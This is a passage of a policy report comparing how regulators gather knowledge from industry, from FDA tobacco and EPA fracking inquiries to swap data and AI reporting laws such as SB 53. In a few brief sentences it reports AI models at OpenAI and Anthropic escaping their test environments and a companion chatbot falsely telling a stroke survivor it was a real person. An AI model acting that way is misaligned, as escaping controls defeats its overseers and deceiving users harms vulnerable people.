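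The FDA's best discovery was Y-1, a tobacco plant that the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson had bred to contain about twice the usual amount of nicotine. Investigators found a Brazilian patent application for the plant, and then customs invoices showing that more than half a million pounds of Y-1 had entered the United States. FDA Commissioner David Kessler described the findings to a House subcommittee in June 1994. By then the company had admitted to holding several million pounds of the tobacco and using it in five brands. Former industry scientists, including Brown & Williamson's research chief Jeffrey Wigand, helped the agency understand its findings.

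The information was new to the government, and officials could check the insiders' accounts against documents. The information also arrived in time. The FDA proposed restrictions on selling and advertising cigarettes to minors in August 1995 and made them final a year later, about two and a half years after Kessler first said publicly that the agency might act. The inquiry therefore met all four tests for usable knowledge, but in 2000 the Supreme Court struck down the rule, holding by five votes to four that Congress had never given the FDA authority over tobacco. Congress gave the agency that authority in 2009.

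A subpoena might have produced this evidence sooner, but the FDA would not have known to ask about Y-1 before insiders and the patent records led it there.

### Fracking: good records, but not the ones that mattered

In 2009 Congress urged the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to study whether hydraulic fracturing harms drinking water. Fracturing companies pump water, sand and chemicals underground at high pressure to release oil and gas. In September 2010 the EPA asked nine of these companies for information about their chemicals, methods and sites. Eight agreed to cooperate, and the agency subpoenaed the ninth, Halliburton, that November. From the companies' answers, the agency got a list of about 25,000 wells. In 2011 it selected about 350 of these wells and asked the nine companies that operated them for their well files.

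From these records and other sources, the EPA learned a good deal about how companies built wells and what they put into them. Its final assessment, in December 2016, listed 1,084 chemicals used in fracturing fluids, but the agency had good long-term toxicity figures for fewer than a tenth of them. The agency also found that companies had withheld at least one ingredient as a trade secret in more than 70% of their entries in a public database.

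The EPA most needed measurements of groundwater before and after drilling, but companies had rarely taken them, so there was little for a subpoena to uncover. The agency planned to take such measurements itself at new wells, but it and the companies never agreed on suitable sites.

This gap weakened its conclusions. A draft in June 2015 reported no evidence of "widespread, systemic impacts" on drinking water. The agency's scientific advisers objected that the agency had not supported this claim with numbers, and the final version dropped it. The final version concluded that fracturing can affect drinking water in some circumstances, but that the data were too limited to say how often.

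The inquiry took more than six years, and in that time fractured wells came to supply about half of US crude oil. Much of what the EPA learned was reliable and new to the agency, but it came late and answered only part of the question. No federal drinking-water rule for fracturing followed. Congress had exempted most fracturing from the main drinking-water law in 2005 and left the exemption in place.

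### AI partnerships: a report without a decision

In January 2024 the FTC sent study orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to find out whether the large cloud computing companies were gaining too much influence over AI developers by investing in them. The FTC (2025) announced the staff report on 17 January 2025, just under a year later, which is quick for a study order.

The staff read terms that the public knew only in outline. They found that the cloud companies had obtained shares of the developers' revenue and certain rights to be consulted or to exercise control. The developers had committed to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services. The partnerships could also give investors sensitive technical and business information that rivals lacked.

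This information was probably new to the agency, and it was more reliable than press reports because the companies were legally compelled to provide it. It is much harder to find evidence that the report influenced any decision. The report proposed no rule or lawsuit, and it came out three days before a change of administration. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman on 20 January, had dissented from the part that discussed possible effects on competition.

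The facts also began to go out of date almost immediately. On 21 January, Microsoft announced that it had given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity in exchange for a right of first refusal.

### Companion chatbots: lawmakers who did not wait

The FTC opened its next AI study in September 2025, after reports that chatbots designed to act as friends or romantic partners had harmed children. It voted 3–0 to send orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, its parent company Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. According to the list of topics published by Tech Policy Press, the agency asked how the companies approve characters, test for harm before and after release, inform parents, enforce age limits and use what people tell the chatbots.

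The report had not yet come out in June 2026, nine months after the orders. Ferguson told MLex (2026) that it could give lawmakers solid evidence in a debate that had relied on anecdotes and a few prominent cases, and that it would also guide the FTC's enforcement.

Many lawmakers had already acted. California enacted a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, a month after the FTC sent its orders. By August 2026 state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose, who works at a think tank wary of heavy technology regulation, thinks many of the bills copy measures that have not worked for social media. A study of what the chatbot companies have tried might have helped settle that argument. It may still help Congress, but it came too late for California's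 law.

The orders also concentrated on children and teenagers. In February 2026, US Senators Scott and Gillibrand (2026) asked the FTC to look at older people as well. They described a stroke survivor whose AI companion repeatedly told him it was a real person, then gave him a fake address to meet at. A study order only collects answers to the questions that seemed important when staff wrote it, so adding a new group of users means sending new questions.

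The FTC has taken a different route with the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that the agency confirmed in September 2026 that it had been investigating several AI companies since the summer over risks to consumers. Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026), relaying CNBC, reported that the agency was preparing to demand documents and testimony from executives. The document demands went out in October. Because the agency is investigating particular companies, it needs no approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, however many it questions. But an investigation does not normally end in a public report. If the FTC brings no case, lawmakers and other regulators may never see most of what it learns.

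## What did reporting schemes for nanomaterials and financial swaps produce?

Agencies can send legal demands only to companies they think of questioning, while through a reporting requirement officials can learn about firms and products they had never heard of. Governments tried both voluntary and compulsory reporting for nanomaterials, which makes them a good test of whether reporting has to be compulsory. Financial swaps show that compulsory reports may not be enough, because US dealers filed them as required, yet for years the regulator could do little with them.

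### What worried regulators about nanomaterials

A nanomaterial has structures between about 1 and 100 nanometres (nm) across. A human hair is 80,000 to 100,000 nm wide, according to EPA's *Control of Nanoscale Materials under the Toxic Substances Control Act*. At the nanoscale, a familiar substance can become stronger, lighter or more reactive, and manufacturers use such materials in sunscreen, paint, textiles and food. Small particles have more surface for their weight than large ones, and chemical reactions happen at the surface, so a substance that is harmless in lumps may be harmful as a very fine powder.

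Carbon nanotubes caused the most specific concern, because some are long and thin like asbestos fibres. In 2008 researchers at the University of Edinburgh injected nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found that certain forms caused reactions similar to those from some types of asbestos. The UK Government (2009) noted that this did not prove nanotubes would cause the same disease, and that it knew of no harm from any nanomaterial. But the absence of known harm was not very reassuring, because Defra (2009), the British environment ministry, acknowledged that there was very little evidence for judging the risks.

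Existing law did not fill the gap. A US company must notify EPA before it makes a new chemical, but the agency treats a nanoscale form of an existing chemical as the same chemical if their molecules are the same. So a company could start selling nanoscale titanium dioxide, for example, without telling the agency.

### Two voluntary schemes

Britain went first, in September 2006, when Defra invited companies and researchers to send whatever data they had on the nanomaterials they made or used. The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering supported the idea, but advised the government to make the scheme compulsory without delay if few took part. *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* (Bergeson, 2008) counted nine submissions after 20 months, two of them from academics, and none in the latest quarter. The scheme had received 13 submissions when it closed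 in September 2008.

The Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, which advised the government, then recommended compulsory reporting. Ministers preferred to try a revised voluntary scheme first and said they would reconsider compulsory reporting if industry did not respond. They expected European chemicals law to require some reporting eventually and did not want to burden companies twice. They also rejected a proposal to require companies to report any reasonable suspicion of danger in return for some protection from prosecution.

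EPA spent more than two and a half years consulting before it launched its own voluntary scheme, the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, in January 2008. It contacted over 150 companies and promoted the scheme at more than 30 meetings. Companies could join a basic programme by sending the information they already had, or an in-depth one by paying for new safety tests.

EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) records that 29 companies and trade associations had reported 123 materials by December 2008. Most submissions described the materials, their uses and how workers handled them. Very few included studies of toxicity or of what happens to the material in the environment. Only four companies joined the in-depth programme, and EPA concluded that most companies were "not inclined to voluntarily test their nanoscale materials".

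EPA had no list of who made nanomaterials, so it could not tell from the submissions how many it was missing. Staff built a rough baseline from two outside databases, a trade directory of nanomaterials for sale and an inventory of consumer products advertised as containing them. They estimated that about 90% of the nanomaterials likely to be on the market had gone unreported. This estimate is very uncertain because neither database had verified its entries, and the trade directory mixed research samples with commercial products and included foreign suppliers. Even so, it seems unlikely that the scheme was comprehensive.

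EPA also could not be sure that the companies that did take part had reported all their materials. Some gave no toxicity data because they had never done the tests, and others may have withheld data because doing so can benefit an industry. Denison (2009), a scientist at the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund, criticised the voluntary approach in *Nano reporting goes mandatory*, arguing that governments could not judge how complete or selective the data were.

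Through the scheme, EPA discovered several makers of carbon nanotubes and fullerenes (hollow carbon molecules) that had not notified it of a new chemical as required. It followed up with them. EPA staff also learned which questions to include in a future rule. The most important decision to come out of the scheme was to consider making companies report.

### Two compulsory schemes

France made reporting mandatory from the start. Since 2013 anyone who makes, imports or distributes more than 100 grams a year of a substance in nanoparticle form has had to report what it is, how much there is and what it is for. In the first half of that year 933 respondents filed 3,409 declarations, according to the Food Packaging Forum, a Swiss foundation. The authorities rejected nearly a fifth as mistaken. The rest showed that France produced about 279,000 tonnes of nanomaterials a year and imported another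 143,000. No voluntary scheme had come close to giving a government a national total. A year later the number of declarations had tripled to 10,417, JD Supra reported.

The register's details were much less reliable than its totals. In *Nanomaterials* (2020), ANSES, the French health and safety agency that runs the register, reviewed 52,000 reports from 2013 to 2017. It found that 90% of the data describing the particles, such as their size and surface charge, were unusable, and that only 10% of reports gave correct information on how companies used the material. Toxicologists need both kinds of information to judge a risk. ANSES put much of the blame on concessions the government had made to help companies in the early years. Companies kept using them, and no system checked the entries.

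The figures on use could also be misleading. The Food Packaging Forum noted that 71% of the nanomaterials registered in the 2014 data fell under agriculture, forestry and fishing. The published report did not list the products that contained them. Every distributor in a supply chain has to file, so a category with many distributors may look larger than it is.

EPA took far longer to act. It said in January 2009 that it would consider requiring companies to provide information, but it did not propose a rule until April 2015 or issue one until January 2017, under section 8(a) of the Toxic Substances Control Act. Companies must report each nanomaterial only once, and must report new ones before they start making them. The exemptions in EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) are broad, covering companies with sales under $11 million a year, small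 quantities for research, and most materials that EPA has already reviewed as new chemicals. Companies must hand over any safety studies they have but need not carry out new ones, so a firm can comply without ever testing its product.

In 2020 EPA forecast 285 reports a year in its *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)*, an application to renew the rule's approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Over the next three years it received 27 in total. In its 2024 supporting statement, EPA cut the forecast to nine a year. The shortfall could mean that few materials qualify, the exemptions are too generous, or companies are ignoring the rule, but EPA did not say which.

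An agency renewing its approval to collect information must also state how it has used what it collected. EPA instead listed ways it would or might use the information. Officials may have used some reports without mentioning it there, but it is hard to find a decision based on them.

The agency has done more with the notices that companies must file before making a new chemical. As of May 2025, EPA had received 90 reports under the 2017 rule and reviewed almost 300 new-chemical notices for nanomaterials since 2005, according to *OECD Tour de Table Includes Information on TSCA Developments Regarding Nanomaterials* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026). The notices cover a longer period, so the yearly rates are not very different. But a company filing a notice has to wait for EPA's review, and the agency has used these reviews to require protective equipment, forbid releases into rivers and sometimes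 order tests, even when it has little data on the material. A section 8(a) report requires no decision from EPA, so officials can file it without acting on it.

| Scheme | Who reported | Quality of the information | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British voluntary scheme, 2006–08 | 13 responses | Too few to describe the industry | Ministers favoured another voluntary scheme |
| US voluntary scheme, from 2008 | 29 companies and associations, 123 materials by December 2008 | Fair on properties and uses, very little on toxicity | EPA decided to consider compulsory reporting |
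| French compulsory register, from 2013 | 933 reporters in the first round, covering 243 to 422 substances | Useful national totals, but 90% of particle data unusable | ANSES called for stricter reporting in 2020 |
| US one-time compulsory rule, from 2017 | 37 companies by 2024, 90 reports by May 2025 | Only what companies already knew | EPA listed only intended uses |

Mandatory reporting therefore helped a great deal in France but much less in the United States, where the rule exempted so much. A country that wants to know the size of an industry probably has to make reporting mandatory and set a low threshold, though neither step makes the reports accurate.

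### Secrecy as an obstacle

Companies often send such material as confidential business information, which the agency agrees not to publish. EPA concluded from other countries' voluntary schemes that companies would not take part without this protection. But the protection limited who could learn from the data. EPA explained on its web page *Non-Confidential Submissions under the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* that it could not post submissions containing confidential material. It did post edited versions where companies supplied them. EPA could give only limited detail about individual submissions, even in its own report on the scheme.

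EPOnline's *EDF* (2009) reports the Environmental Defense Fund's complaint that companies had kept much of the information from the public by claiming it was confidential. The 2017 rule requires companies to justify such claims, which EPA estimates takes about an hour per report.

French law keeps much of the information identifying registered substances confidential, and a decree lists the public bodies that may see the register. ANSES wants the government to revise both so that more health researchers can use the data. Secrecy probably also let the errors last longer, because outside toxicologists would have noticed unusable measurements quickly, but most of them could not see the entries.

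### Why the United States made dealers report swaps

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on something changeable, such as an interest rate. A company with a variable-rate loan can agree to pay a bank a fixed rate and receive variable payments in return, which protects it if rates rise. In a credit default swap, one party pays a regular fee and the other promises to pay out if a borrower defaults.

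Before 2008, dealers mostly arranged swaps privately, and no regulator could see who owed what to whom. The insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps on a huge amount of mortgage-related debt. When the housing market collapsed, AIG could not meet its obligations. The US government rescued it in September 2008, partly because officials feared that its failure would bring down banks that relied on it.

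The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required dealers to send the details of every swap to a repository, a private company that stores the records for regulators. Markets Media describes central reporting as one of three pillars of the reform, along with new rules on where firms trade swaps and the use of clearing houses, which stand between the parties and pay if one of them fails. Most swaps came under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which until then had mainly overseen futures. Reporting began at the end of 2012, and one of its purposes was to let the CFTC spot positions large enough to destabilise the market.

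### Data that nobody could search

In 2012 the bank JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on credit default swaps that its London office had built up. The position was so big that other traders nicknamed the man behind it the London Whale. In March 2013 a CFTC commissioner, Scott O'Malia, said that the agency's staff "cannot find the London Whale" in its files, according to Route Fifty (2013). A Senate subcommittee had published a 300-page account of the trades the week before. The failure may be partly because many of the trades predated the reporting rules, though the rules also covered older swaps.

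In his speech *CFTC's Implementation of Dodd-Frank*, O'Malia (2013) blamed the agency's haste for the problems with its swap data. The CFTC had told dealers what to report but not what format to use, so each dealer sent the data as its own systems stored them. Each swap could come with more than a thousand fields, many of them blank. *CFTC drowning in new data, O'Malia says* (2013), a Reuters story reposted by The OTC Space, adds that none of the agency's programs could load the data without crashing, even though only thousands of swaps were arriving each day.

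Suppose three dealers each report a $10 million swap with the same bank. The first enters the amount as 10,000,000, the second enters 10 because its system counts in millions, and the third types "USD 10m". They call the bank "First National", "FNB" and "client 4471". An official who searches for "First National" finds one $10 million swap, although the bank has three totaling $30 million. Adding up all three reported amounts gives 10,000,010, because the computer reads the second entry as ten dollars and skips the third.

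Clearing made totals even harder to calculate. When a clearing house takes on a swap, it replaces the original contract with two new ones, one with each party. If nobody marks the original as closed, the database shows three live swaps.

A shared code for each company solves the naming problem. Before reporting began, O'Malia said in a speech on the CFTC website that the agency was working to give US firms such codes, called legal entity identifiers, in time for the first reports. But there was no equivalent code for each type of swap, and some foreign privacy laws prevented dealers from naming their clients, so the CFTC let those dealers hide the names.

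WatersTechnology's *CFTC Unable to Perform “Basic” Analysis of Swap Data* covers a speech O'Malia gave in London in March 2014, more than a year after reporting began. He said the agency still could not use the data in the repositories to measure risk in the market. O'Malia often criticised how the agency was carrying out Dodd-Frank, and he left later that year to run the swap industry's trade association, so he had reasons to dwell on its failures. But his account holds up, because the CFTC later spent years correcting the faults he described.

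### Fixing the fields

The CFTC adopted new reporting rules in September 2020 and required dealers to comply from December 2022, almost exactly ten years after the first reports. The new rules replace broad categories with about 130 fields for each swap and specify each field's meaning, format and allowed values. In the invented example, all three dealers would have to enter the amount as 10,000,000 and give the bank's 20-character code.

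Each swap also keeps the same unique identifier from beginning to end, which makes it easier to match a new contract with the one it replaced. Repositories have to check reports as they arrive and reject those with missing or impossible entries, so dealers have to correct mistakes while they still have the details. The CFTC based many of its definitions on ones that regulators from several countries had agreed on, so data is easier to combine across borders. Standard codes for types of swap followed in January 2024.

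Staff had made the old data partly usable before the rewrite by putting a lot of work into cleaning them. In 2018 CFTC economists calculated that US interest rate swaps with a headline value of $179 trillion amounted to about $15 trillion once they cancelled out offsetting contracts between the same parties and adjusted for the time left on each contract.

That year the data also led the CFTC to keep a rule looser than planned. Firms that deal in more than a set value of swaps each year must register with the CFTC, and the threshold was due to fall from $8 billion to $3 billion. The commissioners kept it at $8 billion after staff found that about 98% of swaps already involved at least one registered dealer, so a lower threshold would add little. The data on some types of swap were too poor to give reliable values, and staff had to count transactions instead, but the information was new, timely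 and reliable enough to inform the decision.

Swaps on individual companies' shares went unreported for longer. Congress had put them under a different regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, and firms did not have to start reporting them until November 2021. In March that year, the investment firm Archegos had collapsed after using such swaps to make enormous bets on a few companies. Its banks lost more than $10 billion, and each had known little about what the firm owed the others.

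Confidentiality was less of a problem for swaps than for nanomaterials, because the CFTC could see the parties' names even though the public could not. Sharing the data with other regulators was harder, because Dodd-Frank originally required them to promise to cover a repository's legal costs before they could see its data. Many foreign authorities could not make that promise, and Congress dropped the condition in 2015.

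### Common definitions and people to read the data

Officials have to agree on what counts as one nanomaterial before they can count them. EPA's voluntary scheme treated 10 nm and 20 nm particles of the same compound as two nanomaterials, so it counted 123 materials from only 58 chemicals. The French authorities could say only that their first round covered between 243 and 422 substances. France requires a report if at least half the particles are in the nanoscale range, while the US rule exempts a substance only if less than 1% of its weight is in that range. Because of these differences, nobody can add the two countries' figures together or compare them. Lawmakers regulating AI face the same difficulty when they have to decide whether an updated model is a new one.

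Setting the definitions early has a drawback when the technology is poorly understood. At a 2007 EPA meeting, some experts wanted the agency to collect as much information as possible, because nobody knew which properties of a nanomaterial would turn out to be dangerous. Others wanted to focus on the properties most likely to cause harm, since testing is expensive. A form with a few fixed fields may leave out the one that matters, but a form that asks for everything tends to come back mostly blank, as the CFTC found.

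The CFTC had less excuse than EPA, because banks had traded swaps for decades and knew what a swap's terms were. It could have agreed on the reporting fields with dealers and run a trial before reporting began. For a newer technology, a sensible compromise would be to standardise the facts that are already clear, such as the maker's identity, the quantity and the date, and let companies describe anything else in their own words. Software can check the standardised facts, but staff would have to read the descriptions.

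Agencies often underestimate that work. When Congress made the CFTC responsible for the swaps market, the agency had roughly 700 staff, about as many as in the 1990s. Its chairman, Gary Gensler, put the swaps market at almost eight times the size of the futures market. In the spring of 2013, after the data had begun to arrive, O'Malia was still calling for a unit of full-time staff to check and interpret them (Flanagan 2013, *CFTC Prepares for Swap Reporting*).

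EPA's plans for the 2017 nanomaterials rule were even more modest. In its 2024 supporting statement, the agency set aside 236 staff hours a year, about six working weeks, for answering companies' questions, processing data and reviewing confidentiality claims. This includes no time for scientists to assess what the reports show about risk, though they may do that under another budget. The Paperwork Reduction Act also requires agencies to estimate how much time their forms take companies to complete, and EPA did so in detail, down to the 0.17 hours that an experienced company needs to submit one.

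## What have governments learned from the reports AI companies must file?

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that set up the first compulsory US reporting scheme for AI models. Section 4.2 required the Commerce Department to collect information from every company developing or planning to develop a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a large general-purpose model that could seriously endanger national security. Each company had to describe its training plans, who held the model's weights and how it protected them, and how the model performed in red-teaming, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous. The order applied at first to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mostly on biological sequences such as DNA. No publicly known model had yet passed the higher figure, so officials hoped to learn about the next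 generation of models before companies built them.

A president needs a statute to demand information from private companies, and Congress had passed none about AI. Biden's order relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president survey industries for information relevant to "the national defense". Bullock (2024) explains in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* that officials had mostly used it for one-off studies of defence suppliers, though one of those studies, in 1994, was of the AI industry. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian group, objected that the Act was for emergencies. Bullock thinks the order was lawful, because Congress has widened the Act's definition of "national defense" to cover matters such as critical infrastructure, and presidents of both parties have stretched the Act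 further than Biden did, one of them to get natural gas to California during the energy crisis of 2000–01.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, sent a first survey to selected AI companies in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent version. Every quarter, a US company would tell BIS whether it planned to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, or acquire a very large computing cluster, in the next six months. BIS would then send the company questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them and seven days to answer any follow-ups. The questions would have to cover red-teaming results and the security of the model's weights, but BIS could also ask about other topics. It expected the rule to cover at most about 15 companies.

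This design avoided a problem faced by the nanomaterials and swaps regulators, who had to fix their forms before they knew which answers would matter. BIS would learn from a short notice who was about to train a large model, and staff could then write questions to suit that model. This would only have worked if staff knew what to ask, and Bullock saw the rule partly as a way for BIS to gain that experience.

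The companies accepted the reporting requirement in principle. Anthropic asked to report twice a year instead of quarterly and wanted BIS to guard the answers carefully. OpenAI wanted standardised questions and limits on what the government could do with the information. Bullock expected some version of the rule to come into force soon. But BIS had not finished the rule when Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, and no final rule followed.

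Very little in the public record shows what the government did with the answers to the 2024 survey. Section 705 lets officials keep them confidential, and BIS did not publish them. BIS described the survey as a pilot for the proposed rule, so the answers probably helped it choose the rule's questions. It may also have drawn on them in January 2025, when it restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced models under a rule it abandoned that May. The survey may well have given officials new information in time to use it, but nobody outside the government can tell whether it influenced a decision.

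### What California asks for

After the federal scheme ended, the states took over. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and follows the "trust but verify" approach that Bommasani and colleagues recommended to the governor. Ronald Reagan often used that phrase about nuclear arms treaties with the Soviet Union. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles let each side inspect the other's sites, but SB 53 gives California no right to enter a laboratory or test a model. Companies write their own safety rules. To verify compliance, the state relies mainly on fines for companies that break those rules or make false statements, protections for whistleblowers, and mandatory reports of serious incidents.

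The main duties fall on companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue of more than $500 million the year before. These companies produce three kinds of document, and the European Union asks for a fourth.

| Document | Required by | Who can read it | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | SB 53 | Anyone | Reviewed every year, with changes published within 30 days |
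| Transparency report | SB 53 | Anyone, apart from redacted parts | At or before the release of a new or substantially changed model |
| Internal-use summary | SB 53 | State officials with a need to know | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company sets |
| Model report | EU code of practice | The AI Office | Before the model goes on the EU market |

A **safety framework** is a company's general plan for preventing catastrophes. It sets out how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, what it will do then, how it protects the model's weights from theft, and who in the company is responsible. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the plan must also cover models that only employees use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's controls. The law doesn't require any particular safeguard, but if a company breaks its own plan, the attorney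 general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

This gives companies an incentive to promise little or word their promises loosely. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework promised for models highly capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the promise to cover only models that could also work alone for long periods. The law's disclosure requirement worked, in that the group could not have made its accusation without the published framework, but the framework was too vague to settle the argument.

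A **transparency report** covers a single model. It lists the model's intended uses and the limits on them, summarises the company's tests for catastrophic risk, and discloses whether outside evaluators took part. The law firm ZwillGen notes that a company can meet this duty by publishing a model card, which many developers already release with a new model, and that it may redact trade secrets and security details.

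An **internal-use summary** goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. It condenses the company's assessments of the danger from models it uses in-house, including some the public may not know about. An earlier draft of the bill would have made these assessments public. A California Assembly analysis lists dropping that requirement among several changes that narrowed the bill, along with cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

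### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's legislature first passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that it would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, which makes it a substantive rule. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would rewrite it to match California's law, and they amended it in 2026. Companies' duties under the law start on 1 January 2027. They will report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, New York's bank and insurance regulator, whose staff at least have long experience reading company filings.

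Illinois followed in 2026 and went further than the other two states by requiring independent third-party audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). Auditors can compare what a company does with what it has published, a task California mostly leaves to whistleblowers and the attorney general. How much the audits reveal will depend on the access companies give auditors.

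The American Enterprise Institute, comparing the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable argument for starting with transparency, but the spread of these laws is not evidence that the reports are useful. Hochul said New York's law was based on California's, but she signed it 13 days before California's took effect, when that law did not yet require any reports.

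The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the AI Office, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to meet these duties. A company that signs the code's safety chapter sends the AI Office a model report before putting a new model on the European market. In the report, the company must justify the release by setting out its risk analysis, its safeguards and the findings of any outside evaluators. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

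A European model report should therefore give regulators more information than a Californian transparency report does, but give the public much less. The AI Office keeps model reports confidential, and public accounts of their contents are hard to find. One hint that the reports left gaps is that the Commission sent some developers safety questions in August 2026, many of which a good model report should already answer. The Commission may instead have been asking companies that had not signed the code, or checking information it already had.

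### What the filings added

Most of what SB 53 has made public was already public. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023 and Google did in 2024, before any law required one. According to the think tank Brookings, much of the law "codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow".

Making these practices compulsory still matters, because companies had been following them less consistently. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing a first model card for it, and that July xAI released Grok 4 without one. At the end of 2025 the news site CalMatters reported that AI companies' average transparency score from Bommasani's research group at Stanford had fallen over the past year, and that only three of the 13 companies studied regularly reported incidents. SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to publish late or not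 at all. The law probably does more to keep companies publishing what they already disclosed than to produce new information.

The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) gives a similar reason for the law on its reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. It says the main developers had already made frameworks an industry custom, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". SB 53 does more to make reports sufficient than to make them consistent, because each company still picks its own tests, danger levels and format. Anthropic has ranked models by "AI Safety Level", OpenAI has used "High" and "Critical", and Google has used "Critical Capability Levels". An official who reads that one company's model is "High" for biology and another's is at Level 3 cannot tell from those labels which is more dangerous. The CFTC had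 the same trouble when every dealer described its swaps in its own way.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, drawn partly from practice in nuclear power, aviation and finance, and gave reasons for each score so that others could check it. The median company got 18%. The standard was demanding, no law required AI companies to meet it, and the scoring came before SB 53 took effect. But the results showed that outsiders can compare published frameworks, and that few of the frameworks contained much of what a regulator in those industries would expect.

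Ziosi and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on putting SB 53 into practice, count the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape the law for years. Frameworks with too little detail will be hard to compare or enforce, but if California fixes the format too tightly, companies may end up filling in fields that no longer describe the danger. The compromise suggested by the swaps case would suit frameworks too. The state could standardise a few facts, such as which tests a company ran, on which version of the model and with what score, and let companies explain the rest in prose.

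Rules on training data have a similar weakness. A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers to post a summary of the data they trained on, and the EU's version of this summary must list the most heavily scraped websites. An author can learn from the EU summary that a company copied a website, but usually not whether it used a particular book or article. A safety official can seldom tell from a list of websites whether the training data included dangerous biological research.

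The internal-use summaries are the most likely to contain something new because they cover the models that outsiders know least about. The break-ins of summer 2026 involved models being tested inside the companies. A company on the default schedule should have sent three summaries by December 2026.

### Who reads them

California lets only staff with "a specific need to know" see the internal-use summaries. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services to pass incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government. It provides no such route for the summaries, which are the filings most likely to contain something new. The office must also publish an anonymised report every year from January 2027, but only on incidents.

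The office may also find the summaries hard to judge, because they give a company's conclusions without the full assessments, and the state has no power of its own to repeat the tests. Bommasani told CalMatters that the law's effect would depend heavily on enforcement and the responsible agencies' resources. The office has gained some expertise by hiring Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report. Of the report's other contributors, one has moved to Anthropic and another to OpenAI, so the state is competing with the companies it oversees for a small group of specialists.

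The public documents have more readers, including researchers, rival companies and campaign groups, who do some of the checking for free. A campaign group, for example, compared GPT-5.3-Codex with OpenAI's promises. Without such readers, unusable data can go uncorrected, as it did for years in France's nanomaterials register, whose entries few outsiders could see.

### Have the reports changed a rule?

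California has begun to revise SB 53 because of news stories rather than company reports. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to the law after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models got out of their test environments (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The public heard about OpenAI's case from the company and outside investigators. Mission Local reported that a state official told a hearing in August that the case "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. The state therefore learned from SB 53 mostly that the law did not cover the incident people were worried about.

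In November, the agencies recommended that the state set baseline standards itself instead of leaving them to companies, and that it require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The Office of Emergency Services took part in the consultations, so its staff may have drawn on the confidential summaries they had read, though they have not said so publicly.

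On this evidence, the reports have produced little usable knowledge so far. Officials already knew much of the public material, and outsiders cannot judge the private material. It is also early, since SB 53 is less than a year old, the New York duties have not started, and the AI Office could not enforce the EU's rules on models until August 2026. The timing complicates the plan to learn from SB 53 before writing the next law. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on the recommendations when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The first annual incident report is due that same month, so lawmakers may start rewriting SB 53 with very little evidence from it.

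The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency" is insufficient, because the law holds developers to their own commitments without requiring those commitments to be good. This is an objection to SB 53 as a safety rule. The law also has a weakness as a way to gather information, because a company cannot report the results of a test it chose not to run.

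### What the companies object to

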